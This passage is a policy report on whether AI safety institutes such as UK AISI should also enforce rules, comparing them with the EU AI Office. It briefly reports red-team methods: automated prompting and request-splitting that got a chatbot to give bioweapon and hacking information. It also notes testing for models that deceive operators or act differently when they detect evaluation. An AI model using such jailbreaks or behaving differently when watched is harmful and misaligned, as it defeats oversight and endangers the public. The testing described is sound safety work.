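# AI safety institutes and regulators: should the body that tests AI models also have the power to enforce?

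## What AI safety institutes do and what powers they have

An AI safety institute is a government or government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. It focuses on frontier models, which are general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that are among the most capable of their time. The UK founded the first institute in November 2023, and more than half a dozen other governments have since set up similar bodies. Most of these bodies have no legal power over the companies that build the models, so they test what the companies let them test and report what they find.

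A regulator, unlike a body that only tests models, has legal power to set or apply binding requirements and to act against those who break them. The EU has put testing and regulation in one office. The UK has given its testers no legal powers and has no regulator for frontier models. In late 2026, members of parliament were pressing ministers to create one.

"AI safety" is a loose term. Rough's *AI safety* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes it as ways of mitigating potential risks from AI, and notes that people in the field disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Governments wanted their own testers partly because they could not check what companies told them. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that launched the British body, argued for public testing because most evaluation of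 the most advanced models took place inside the firms that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. It added that some tests bear on national security and need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

Researchers define the term differently. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) studied the British, American and Japanese bodies and found that all of them were governmental, technical and concerned with the safety of advanced AI. Araujo, Fort and Guest thought that some other traits, including regulatory powers, fitted the model badly. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, goes further and concludes that the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act, is not really an AI safety institute. The broader definition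 leaves powers out, because defining institutes as bodies without powers would decide in advance whether they should be able to enforce.

### The founding statement and the spread of the model

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the government announced in April 2023 and backed with £100 million. A New York Times report, carried by The Indian Express in May 2026, traces the idea to a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of a summit of governments and companies at Bletchley Park, and was renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025.

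The founding paper stated that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation." It would not designate any system as safe or be responsible for a company's decision to release a model. The government defined an evaluation as an assessment that improves understanding of a model, with no pass mark or conditions for release. Companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their models, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute.

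The same paper, however, gave the institute tasks that would support regulation. Its researchers might develop methods for checking whether an AI system complies with the rules of the UK or other countries. The institute would share its findings, where appropriate, with regulators, policymakers, companies, foreign partners and the public. The UK had no frontier AI regulator at the time, so the promise to share findings with regulators probably had little effect on the companies.

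The US announced its own institute in the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with such a body by October 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the number at ten countries besides the UK, but that figure may include some without a working institute. They link it to the announcement of an international network of institutes, which ten other governments, including the EU, joined in 2024, and members did not need a working institute to join. The Centre for Future Generations left five members, including Germany and Italy, out of its comparison later that year because they had not yet announced much detail.

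### From the access agreement to the report

A test begins with a voluntary access agreement, under which a company lets an institute test its models though no law requires it to. UK AISI has such agreements with the major developers and receives their models before release. In October 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was evaluating models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

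The testers then try to find out what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. In 2023 the UK government set out four areas for this work: capabilities that could help someone cause harm, such as skill in hacking or biology; effects on society, such as bias and manipulation; the strength of the model's safeguards; and abilities that might let the model escape human control, such as deceiving its operators.

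Some of this testing is red teaming, in which experts act as attackers. The New York Times reporter watched four of the institute's staff ask a chatbot for the ingredients of a biological weapon. The chatbot refused. The team then used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated questions and prompts until the model produced the list and a procedure. The same team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking tips. Other tests measure skill. One requires a model to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. The institute also studies whether models detect that they are being tested and behave differently, because that would undermine every other test.

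A successful attack on a safeguard proves that the safeguard can fail, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the testers lacked time or skill. The UK government acknowledged from the start that evaluators can underestimate a model and that tests may not find the limits of what it can do. An institute can therefore say that a model is dangerous with more confidence than it can say that one is safe, which matters a good deal for any proposal to make release depend on a test.

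After testing a model, UK AISI reports privately to the company. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and then report back. The institute shares much of its work only with the companies and certain government agencies, but it publishes some findings quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it held back from general release because of its ability to find security flaws, and UK AISI released its findings six days later. The institute also gives away some of its tools, including Inspect, its open-source software for running evaluations. Independent evaluators and several other national institutes use Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

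### Testing, advising, setting rules and enforcing

Testing, advising, setting rules and enforcing them are separate activities, though public discussion often confuses them. The 32-step network attack can illustrate each one. Testing means having a new model attempt the attack and recording how far it gets. Advising means telling the developer which safeguard failed, or telling a minister that government networks are exposed. Setting a rule means deciding that no company may release a model capable of the attack unless certain protections are in place. Enforcing the rule means using legal powers to stop a company from breaking it, or to act against one that already has, by demanding information, imposing a fine, or restricting or halting the product.

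UK AISI tests and advises. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in its AI policy database, lists the institute under advisory bodies. On 30 November 2026 the institute published a letter from its two directors to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham repeated their main conclusion to a committee of MPs that day and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The advice placed no duty on any developer, and Burnham only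 asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

Standards make the line between advising and rule-setting less clear. A standard is a written account of how to do something properly, such as how to test a model for a given danger. Araujo and colleagues treat standards as the most prescriptive thing that institutes do. They describe a range from the American and Japanese bodies, which develop procedures that companies may adopt or ignore, to the EU, where standards feed into law. A government can also make a voluntary standard compulsory later without changing its text. UK AISI is about to move into standards too. Downing Street has said that the institute will publish details of new international standards for the G20 countries to discuss.

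### The main bodies compared

| Body | Founded | Host | Budget or staff, where known | Activities | Legal powers over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 2023 | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | £66m a year; over 100 technical staff | Tests, advises | None |
| CAISI (US) | 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | About $10m a year | Tests, advises, develops voluntary standards | None |
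| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | €46.5m at set-up | Tests, advises, helps set rules, enforces | Enforces the AI Act |
| Japan's institute | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | – | Studies test methods, advises, develops standards | None |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | 2022; safety institute since 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | $37m at set-up | Tests, does research | None |
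| Canada's institute | 2024 | – | C$50m over five years | Tests | None reported |
| South Korea's and India's institutes | After October 2024 | – | – | – | None reported |
| Australia's institute | 2026 | – | – | – | None reported |

Some entries are better supported than others. The entry on UK AISI's lack of powers is based on the government's own statement and recent commentary. The entries for the American, Japanese and Singaporean bodies are based on the two comparisons from 2024, which also supply the EU and Singapore budgets. Entries marked "None reported" have the weakest support, since they are based only on published accounts that describe these institutes as similar to the British one and mention no powers.

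Some institutes have also changed their name or parent department. The British institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) uses a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and puts the center's funding at about one-eighth of the British institute's.

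The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year and priority use of public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, but it cannot legally require companies to respond to it. The EU AI Office started with less money but was backed by a statute. It was slow at first to hire senior technical staff. The Centre for Future Generations noted that more than 100 days after launch, the office still had no chief scientist and no head of its AI safety unit, whereas the British taskforce had brought in well-known researchers within 81 days. That comparison is now two years old and covers only each body's first months.

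### Degrees of access

There are several levels of access to a model, and each lets a tester learn something different, so saying only that an institute "has access" is not very informative.

Testers with the least access use the same chat window or programming interface (API) as customers. They see the model through all the company's filters, so they can learn whether the finished product gives dangerous answers but not much about why. Companies train models to refuse certain requests and place filters around them. Testers who get a version without these safeguards can see what the underlying model is able to do, and so what an attacker would gain by breaking the protections. Without such a version, it can be hard to tell whether a model lacks a skill or is only refusing to show it.

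Internal documents show how the company trained the model, what its own tests found and which incidents it has logged, none of which prompting the model will reveal. Staff time gives an institute access to engineers who know the system and can explain an odd result in minutes or point to a weakness that no document records. The deepest grade of access is to the model weights, the very large set of numbers that make up a trained model. An institute with the weights could run the model on its own computers, retrain it and examine its inner workings, and the company could not watch the tests or cut them short. Companies guard weights closely because anyone who copies them has copied the product.

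When testers get access to a model matters as well as how much access they get. Access before the company releases the model, called pre-deployment access, leaves time to fix a problem while few people can exploit it. A tester could get extensive access too late to affect the release, or very early access but only through the ordinary interface.

UK AISI's place in this range is partly disputed. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created. The institute says that working closely with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". Both accounts could be true if companies discuss their safety methods with the institute but withhold their training data and techniques. Neither account is detailed enough to show exactly what companies share.

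The grades of access also differ in how easily a law could compel them. A statute can compel access to a class of documents or a version of a model by naming it and setting a penalty for withholding it. It is much harder to draft a duty on an engineer to be forthcoming, so an institute with the power to compel access might gain on one grade and lose on another.

### Independent of whom?

Independence can also mean several things. An institute may be independent of regulators, ministers, companies or foreign governments, and UK AISI is much more independent of some of these than of others.

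UK AISI is separate from every regulator, but this separation has not been tested much yet because the UK has no frontier AI regulator. Many UK regulators deal with some harms from AI, but no single body coordinates them, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). When Narayan announced plans for stronger protections in October 2026, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected that they contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). At the EU AI Office, by contrast, testers and enforcers work in the same organisation.

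UK AISI has little formal distance from ministers. It sits inside a government department, and the prime minister could move it to another one by announcement. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the AI Taskforce, the unit that drives the government's overall AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). That strategy covers economic growth from AI as well as safety. The closeness has a benefit, since few technical bodies can brief a prime minister and hear their words repeated in parliament. But Burnham himself asked the institute to publish its November letter, and it is unclear what would happen to a warning that a prime minister did not want to publicise.

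The institute depends on companies for the models it tests and for many of the people who test them. Leung once led the governance team at OpenAI, and the chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Such hiring is probably unavoidable when a few firms employ most of the experts, but it raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. Araujo and colleagues report the criticism that institutes' ties with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. They also think being part of the state gives an institute some leverage, because a company that refuses to cooperate invites stricter measures later.

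Dependence on a foreign government drew less attention until September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked leading developers to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. British ministers have never confirmed a general loss of access, but UK AISI said in a published letter that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

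A reform that strengthens one of these kinds of independence can weaken another. Legal powers would make an institute less reliant on companies' goodwill, but would also turn it into a regulator or tie it to one. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a way to avoid this trade-off. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in British law. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, UK AISI to supply technical evidence, and a new, separate regulator to enforce the resulting requirements. That regulator could pause risky training or prohibit a model's release.

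Under such an arrangement, the institute would formally keep the role the founding statement gave it, testing and advising without powers of its own. But a company deciding whether to hand over a model with its safeguards removed, or to let its engineers talk freely, would know that a bad result could lead to an order not to release the model. The government promised in 2023 that findings would go to regulators, but at the time no regulator could do much with them. If a regulator can act on the findings, it is unclear in what sense the institute is still only an adviser.

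## The case for an institute that only advises

Some argue that the institute should have no powers and should keep some distance from any body that has them. In this argument, testers need information that only the companies have and that a law could not easily extract. Companies share more of it when sharing cannot hurt them. If the findings go to a regulator that can act on them, companies will treat the testers as the regulator's agents, whatever their formal status, and will tell them less.

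Supporters of an advisory institute rarely state the whole argument for it. British ministers have kept their institute advisory since 2023, but they have mostly defended this on other grounds. The 2024 study by Araujo and colleagues comes closer to the full argument, though it also describes the drawbacks of an advisory institute.

### What ministers have told Parliament

In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025) replied for the technology department, in a written answer titled *AI Security Institute*, that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". Under this approach, the regulator for each field also oversees the AI used in it. The data protection regulator, for example, handles an AI system that misuses personal data. Three months later, a member of the House of Lords asked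 about adding binding regulatory functions to the institute's advisory role. Lloyd (2025), in another answer titled *AI Security Institute*, repeated the government's position and described the institute's job as rigorous research into the most serious risks.

The ministers argued in their answers that the institute does not need powers because other bodies already have them, and neither mentioned the goodwill of companies. Their argument works well enough for a system with a specific use, such as a tool for sorting job applications, but less well for a frontier model that could help someone attack a network or make a pathogen, because no sector regulator is responsible for the model itself. Both ministers said "most" AI systems, which leaves room for exceptions.

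One of those exceptions came up in April 2026, when the government was asked whether it saw merit in requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, repeated the point about existing regulators but also cited the institute's close work with companies. He said it had tested more than 30 models and that its findings had led to "tangible changes" before release, but he gave no examples.

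The fullest defence of an advisory institute by Narayan, the AI minister, is in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the transcript of a hearing held that February. He said that regulators mostly act after release, checking whether a product complies with the law, while the institute works with developers beforehand to find and reduce risks. Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could currently block a system in advance, and his only example was the legal conditions on automated decision-making. Dame Chi Onwurah then asked about a statutory footing, meaning an act of parliament that sets out the institute's existence and functions. Narayan answered that the institute's access to models before release was "unparalleled globally" and that he had seen no reason to think a different design would improve it.

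This last answer is an empirical claim, and he promised to keep it under review. It looked weaker by September, after the reported White House request to withhold new models. That month Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*. The government has not announced powers for the institute, but its ministers now defend the existing arrangement less firmly than they did in February.

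### Why companies might tell the testers less

The argument is that the law can force a company to hand over documents but can't force its staff to be frank. An engineer may have seen a model behave oddly once during training, or may suspect that one of the company's own safety tests is too easy. An institute that hasn't heard of these problems won't think to ask about them, so a company could comply exactly with a legal request and still leave the testers unaware of something important.

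The institute's supporters therefore describe its work as a partnership. The AI Security Institute calls itself a research organisation and lists collaboration with top AI companies among its main activities. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said its work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with these companies (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, February 2025). techUK, the trade body for British technology firms, also credits the partnerships with giving the institute its access to models (*The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda*, 2025). All three describe how the institute works, without claiming that the partnerships would fail if the law changed.

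Companies have said they like the arrangement. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Elon Musk supported an "independent referee" that could watch the leading companies and "at least sound the alarm", but he warned governments against "charging in with regulations", according to Sifted's *The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes*. Microsoft's Hector de Rivoire told a panel in 2026 that the company was working with the British institute to review its governance and produce benchmarks for testing, according to Mondaq's *AI Governance*. Companies have reason to prefer a watcher that cannot fine them, so their support is weak evidence that the arrangement protects the public. It is better evidence of how companies would behave, which the argument depends on.

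A company that tells an adviser about a weakness gets expert help in fixing it. If the same disclosure could lead to a fine or a delayed launch, the company will probably involve its lawyers first. Without lying, it could send every question through them, answer only what the testers asked, or avoid running an internal test whose results it would have to hand over. Avoiding the test would be worst for safety, because then even the company would not know about the problem. Aviation and cyber security authorities have also had trouble with people who are afraid to report mistakes.

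The most contested step concerns an institute that has no powers but passes its findings to a body that does. Separating the two bodies may do little to reassure a company deciding what to tell the testers, because it may face the same penalty whether the regulator learns of a weakness from the institute or finds it directly. The institute could promise confidentiality, but a body inside government would struggle to convince companies. A minister can ask to see its findings, a later government can change the rules, and a regulator with the power to demand information might use it on the institute. Companies might also suspect a link whenever a regulator acted soon after a test, even if the testers had told it nothing.

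Araujo and colleagues make part of this argument. They think institutes can work with companies more easily if other agencies do the regulating. But in the same passage they suggest that institutes advise those agencies about risks and how to reduce them, and a nervous company would worry that this advice could pass on what it had told the institute.

UK AISI already has at least one such channel. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the institute coordinates with Ofcom, the communications regulator, and in the same hearing described the institute's access as unparalleled. This suggests that contact with a regulator does not always make companies secretive. Perhaps companies do not much mind regulators hearing about their models, but more likely they do not expect Ofcom to act on what it hears, since its main powers over AI concern online content and do not extend to stopping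 a model's release. The Ofcom example is therefore a poor guide to how companies would treat an institute that reported to a frontier AI regulator.

Findings can also reach a regulator abroad, because the EU AI Office belongs to the same international network as UK AISI. Araujo and colleagues ask how information about models will flow when one institute only does research and another is part of a regulator. Thurnherr (2025) proposes in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* that the UK and US institutes share some categories of information with the network, withhold others and judge the rest case by case. A strict advisory model would need similar rules for sharing information at home.

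Such rules would have a drawback. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained in July 2026 that UK AISI was "disconnected from regulatory action", according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Supporters of a purely advisory institute believe companies keep talking to it because of that disconnection.

### A worked example of disclosure

A simple calculation makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose a company knows about a weakness in its model that the testers have not found. If it discloses the weakness, it gets expert help worth B, but there is a probability p that the disclosure leads to a penalty L. Disclosure is therefore worth B − pL on average. If the company conceals the weakness, there is a probability q that someone finds out, which would cost it M, so concealment is worth −qM. The company discloses if B − pL is greater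 than −qM, or equivalently if

B + qM > pL.

The figures below are invented for illustration. They assume that B is £2 million, L is £50 million and M is £40 million.

| Situation | p | q | B + qM | pL | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser only, no detection | 0 | 0 | £2m | £0 | Disclose |
| Findings may reach a regulator | 0.1 | 0 | £2m | £5m | Conceal |
| Regulator, and concealment is risky | 0.1 | 0.2 | £10m | £5m | Disclose |

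The first two rows show the case for an institute that only advises. When nobody can detect concealment, the company withholds information once p, the chance of a penalty, exceeds B/L, which is 4% here. Above that level, the expected penalty outweighs the value of the help. If the penalty were a blocked launch that cost £500 million, a 0.4% chance would be enough. The testers would lose the information even if the regulator hardly ever acted.

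In the third row, the same formula supports the opposite conclusion. With p still at 0.1, the company discloses once q rises above 0.075, so a law that made concealment fairly easy to detect and punished it heavily could restore disclosure. An advisory institute can raise q somewhat by itself, because a skilled red team will find some weaknesses that a company has hidden. Without a law, though, M consists mainly of embarrassment and lost trust.

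A government could also reduce p while keeping a regulator. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that an Australian parliamentary committee has recommended limited-use protection. Under this protection, regulators could not base penalties on certain information that companies must give to authorities about potential unauthorised activity. Regulators could still impose penalties based on their own independent investigations, so p would not fall to zero. If the protection cut p from 0.1 to 0.03 in the example, pL would be £1.5 million and the company would disclose even with no risk of detection.

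The quantities are unknown, and they probably vary with the weakness. A minor flaw might carry almost no risk of a penalty, while a serious one could stop a launch. If L rises faster than B and M as weaknesses become more serious, companies will conceal the worst ones first. The formula also treats disclosure as a single choice by a calculating company, whereas many employees decide every day how frank to be. Still, it shows that the advisory argument holds only if penalties discourage disclosure and concealment is either hard to detect or has mild consequences when detected.

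### Speed, recruitment and neutrality

Supporters also think an institute without powers works better as a scientific organisation. Araujo and colleagues argue that the first institutes benefited from being small, specialised and free of complicated procedures, in a field that changes much faster than most areas of policy. A body with power over others needs heavier procedures, because the people it affects are entitled to fair treatment. If a test result could block a launch, the company would want to examine the method, dispute the result and appeal, and the testers would have to prepare every result with that in mind. A body whose reports could end up in court would find it hard to match the six days that UK AISI took to evaluate Mythos.

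An institute that only advises may also find it easier to recruit technical experts, though the evidence for this is thinner. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with drawing top technical people into government even though it pays less than private companies. Araujo and colleagues suggest that a focus on technical work helped the British and American institutes hire well-known researchers, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback. Someone who wants to study frontier models may well have little interest in preparing enforcement cases. But these researchers may also have come for early access to models or to serve the public, and they might have accepted the same jobs at a body with enforcement powers. The EU AI Office's slow start in hiring fits the argument, though the European Commission's recruitment rules could explain it equally well.

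The argument from neutrality is that measuring a danger and deciding how much of it to accept are different jobs. Kyle told the Munich conference that the institute's staff were scientists and "not politicians – nor should they be". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants much stronger laws than he did, also distinguishes between evidence and political decisions. A body that did both jobs might be reluctant to publish evidence that one of its earlier decisions was wrong. Companies would also have more reason to attack its science, since discrediting a test could get them out of an order.

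Kyle's speech also shows that a lack of enforcement powers gives an institute little protection from politicians who want to set its research agenda. In it he renamed the institute and announced that its staff were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. Bias had been in the founding paper, so dropping it was a political choice about what to measure, and ministers could make that choice because the institute belonged to their department.

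### Could dependence on goodwill soften the findings?

An institute that relies on companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid offending them, because each company decides whether the institute's staff see its next model. The staff might choose milder words, hold back a report until after a launch or skip the test most likely to embarrass the company. They could do this without being corrupt, and might not notice they were doing it.

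Araujo and colleagues describe a related worry that a voluntary relationship with companies may make governments less willing to regulate effectively. Ministers can point to the institute when asked what they are doing about AI. Narayan did roughly this in April 2026, when he answered a question about mandatory assessments by describing the institute's voluntary ones.

Much of the writing on capture warns of it without reporting a case. Araujo and colleagues cite a *Scientific American* article dated 3 November 2023 for the claim that closeness to companies may make institutes less effective. The Bletchley summit had ended the day before, and the British institute had hardly begun work. Iyer's *From Safety to Innovation* (2024) summarises their study and adds that the problem is "particularly tricky" because institutes need good relationships with companies to get models at all. *Signals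 in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, also takes the concern from earlier work. This repetition makes the concern look better established than it is. Neither Araujo and colleagues nor Iyer gives an example of an institute softening a finding to please a company.

The available evidence is circumstantial. The government announced the institute's new name and narrower focus in the same press release as an agreement with Anthropic to help grow the economy (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, February 2025). The same department was therefore seeking Anthropic's help with growth while its staff tested Anthropic's models. That is a conflict of interest, but nothing in the release suggests that the agreement affected a test.

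Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether an institute has gone easy on a company. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it for Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested. Companies may share more because they can count on this discretion. The American institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic left outsiders with the same problem. Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* notes that the full text was not public and that the announcement named no consequences for ignoring the test results.

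There is also some evidence against capture. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried, as Onwurah reminded the minister at the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Its published letters on Mythos 5.1 and on the limits of current safety techniques were also unflattering to the industry. An institute anxious to please companies would probably not have published any of this. But a finding that every system failed does not put any company at a disadvantage to its rivals. Reporting just before a launch that one company's model was much less safe than the others would take more independence.

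Defenders of the advisory model usually recommend openness as the remedy. Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes prioritize transparency, and CEPA, a think tank on European policy, praises the British institute in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* for publishing its methods and findings through Inspect. Other researchers can check whether a published method is sound, but they cannot tell from it whether the institute used its hardest tests on a particular model, or what it told the company in private.

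The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body that crash-tests cars, shows that a tester without enforcement powers can be blunt. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, proposes a similar body for AI because any regulator needs accurate, current information about risks. The highway institute, however, can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without asking the manufacturer. An AI institute could likewise test a released model without asking the company, but it needs the company's help to test an unreleased one. This puts it under the most pressure to be polite before release, when its advice could do the most good.

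Another reply is that legal powers do not prevent capture. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that mandates without sound institutional design can leave oversight open to capture. The paper is about licensed independent bodies that would check AI systems, but the warning also applies to public regulators, because they too need information and experienced staff from the industry. A captured regulator could arguably do more damage than a captured adviser, because its approval would carry legal weight.

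Funding is part of that design. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends that no money from AI companies should influence the standards that govern them. UK AISI already has a public budget. Legal powers could reduce its dependence on borrowed models but would do little about its hiring from the industry. Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that the advisory model is not the only sensible one, since putting technical expertise and regulatory capacity in a single agency could produce more technically sound rules.

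## The case for giving the institute legal powers

An institute without legal powers cannot force a company to hand over a model. One remedy is to give the institute such powers, so that the people who find a danger can also demand information about it, order a fix and penalise a refusal. The EU has set up its AI Office this way, whereas the Commons committee that reported in November 2026 would give the powers to a separate regulator.

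The case for combining testing with enforcement starts with the shortage of people who can test a frontier model well. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the EU's team as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as "thinner still". In Britain, most of the money has gone to the institute. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (Tony Blair Institute, 2024) put its funding at £400 million until the end of the decade, compared with £10 million to build up existing regulators. A separate frontier regulator would have to recruit from the same small pool, probably taking some of the institute's staff, or ask the institute to explain every result.

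The AI Office's slow hiring gives this argument some support. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the problem to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent all the member states. The Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to a Politico report retold in tportal's Croatian article *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Brussels would have struggled even more to staff two expert bodies. But the Office's hiring trouble also suggests that legal powers do little by themselves to attract experts.

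Supporters can also argue that the people who understand a finding should be able to act on it. Suppose a tester splits a request for instructions on growing a pathogen into harmless-looking parts, and the model answers them. She knows from trying it whether a better filter would stop the attack or whether the company must retrain the model, and she can repeat the attack on the repaired version. A separate regulator would learn all this from a written report. It would have to ask her about anything the report left out, and the company could exploit anything the regulator misunderstood.

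Under a voluntary arrangement, a company that submits its models for testing risks delays and awkward findings, while a rival that refuses avoids both. A legal duty to cooperate applies to both companies. Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, but the Act still binds it. Christoph adds that, under the European Commission's guidelines, companies that haven't signed the code can expect more requests for information than those that have. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also come under the Office's supervision, according to tportal. A legal duty has force only while a company wants to sell in the place that imposes it, so Britain would have less leverage than the EU.

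### What the AI Act allows the EU to do

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required all providers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic risks", which are risks of large-scale harm such as biological attacks, cyber attacks or loss of human control. For the first year, the AI Office could discuss these duties with companies but could not enforce them. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Later that month, the office sent its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

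The powers come in steps. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can request the documents a company must keep and any other information needed to judge its compliance. Each request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before sending one, the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company to ask questions less formally. Lawyers can answer on the company's behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they supply. The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Interviews let investigators question an engineer directly, which they cannot do through a document request, though the engineer may still volunteer nothing.

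Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model if the documents do not show whether the company is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code, through its programming interface or other technical means.

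The Act leaves "other technical means" rather vague, so the Commission filled in the details in July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists access to the model's weights, its internal state while it runs, and the computers that host it. Testers can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed and make the company switch off any logging that would show what the testers were doing. Each of these requirements must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so a narrow question about one safeguard would probably not justify demanding the weights.

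If the Commission is not satisfied, Article 93 allows it to request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a company reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. A company that ignores a request faces a fine. The company can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, the July regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. None of these articles requires a company to obtain approval before an ordinary release.

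Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion. He also gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. This matters for the argument about unwilling companies because a company with a dangerous model might prefer to refuse a test if refusing carried a much smaller fine than failing.

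### Testers and enforcers under one roof

The AI Office is legally part of the Commission. The Act gives the Office the job of evaluating models and reserves measures and fines for the Commission, but the division is less sharp in practice. The Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists the Office's tasks, which include developing tests, investigating possible infringements and requesting corrective action.

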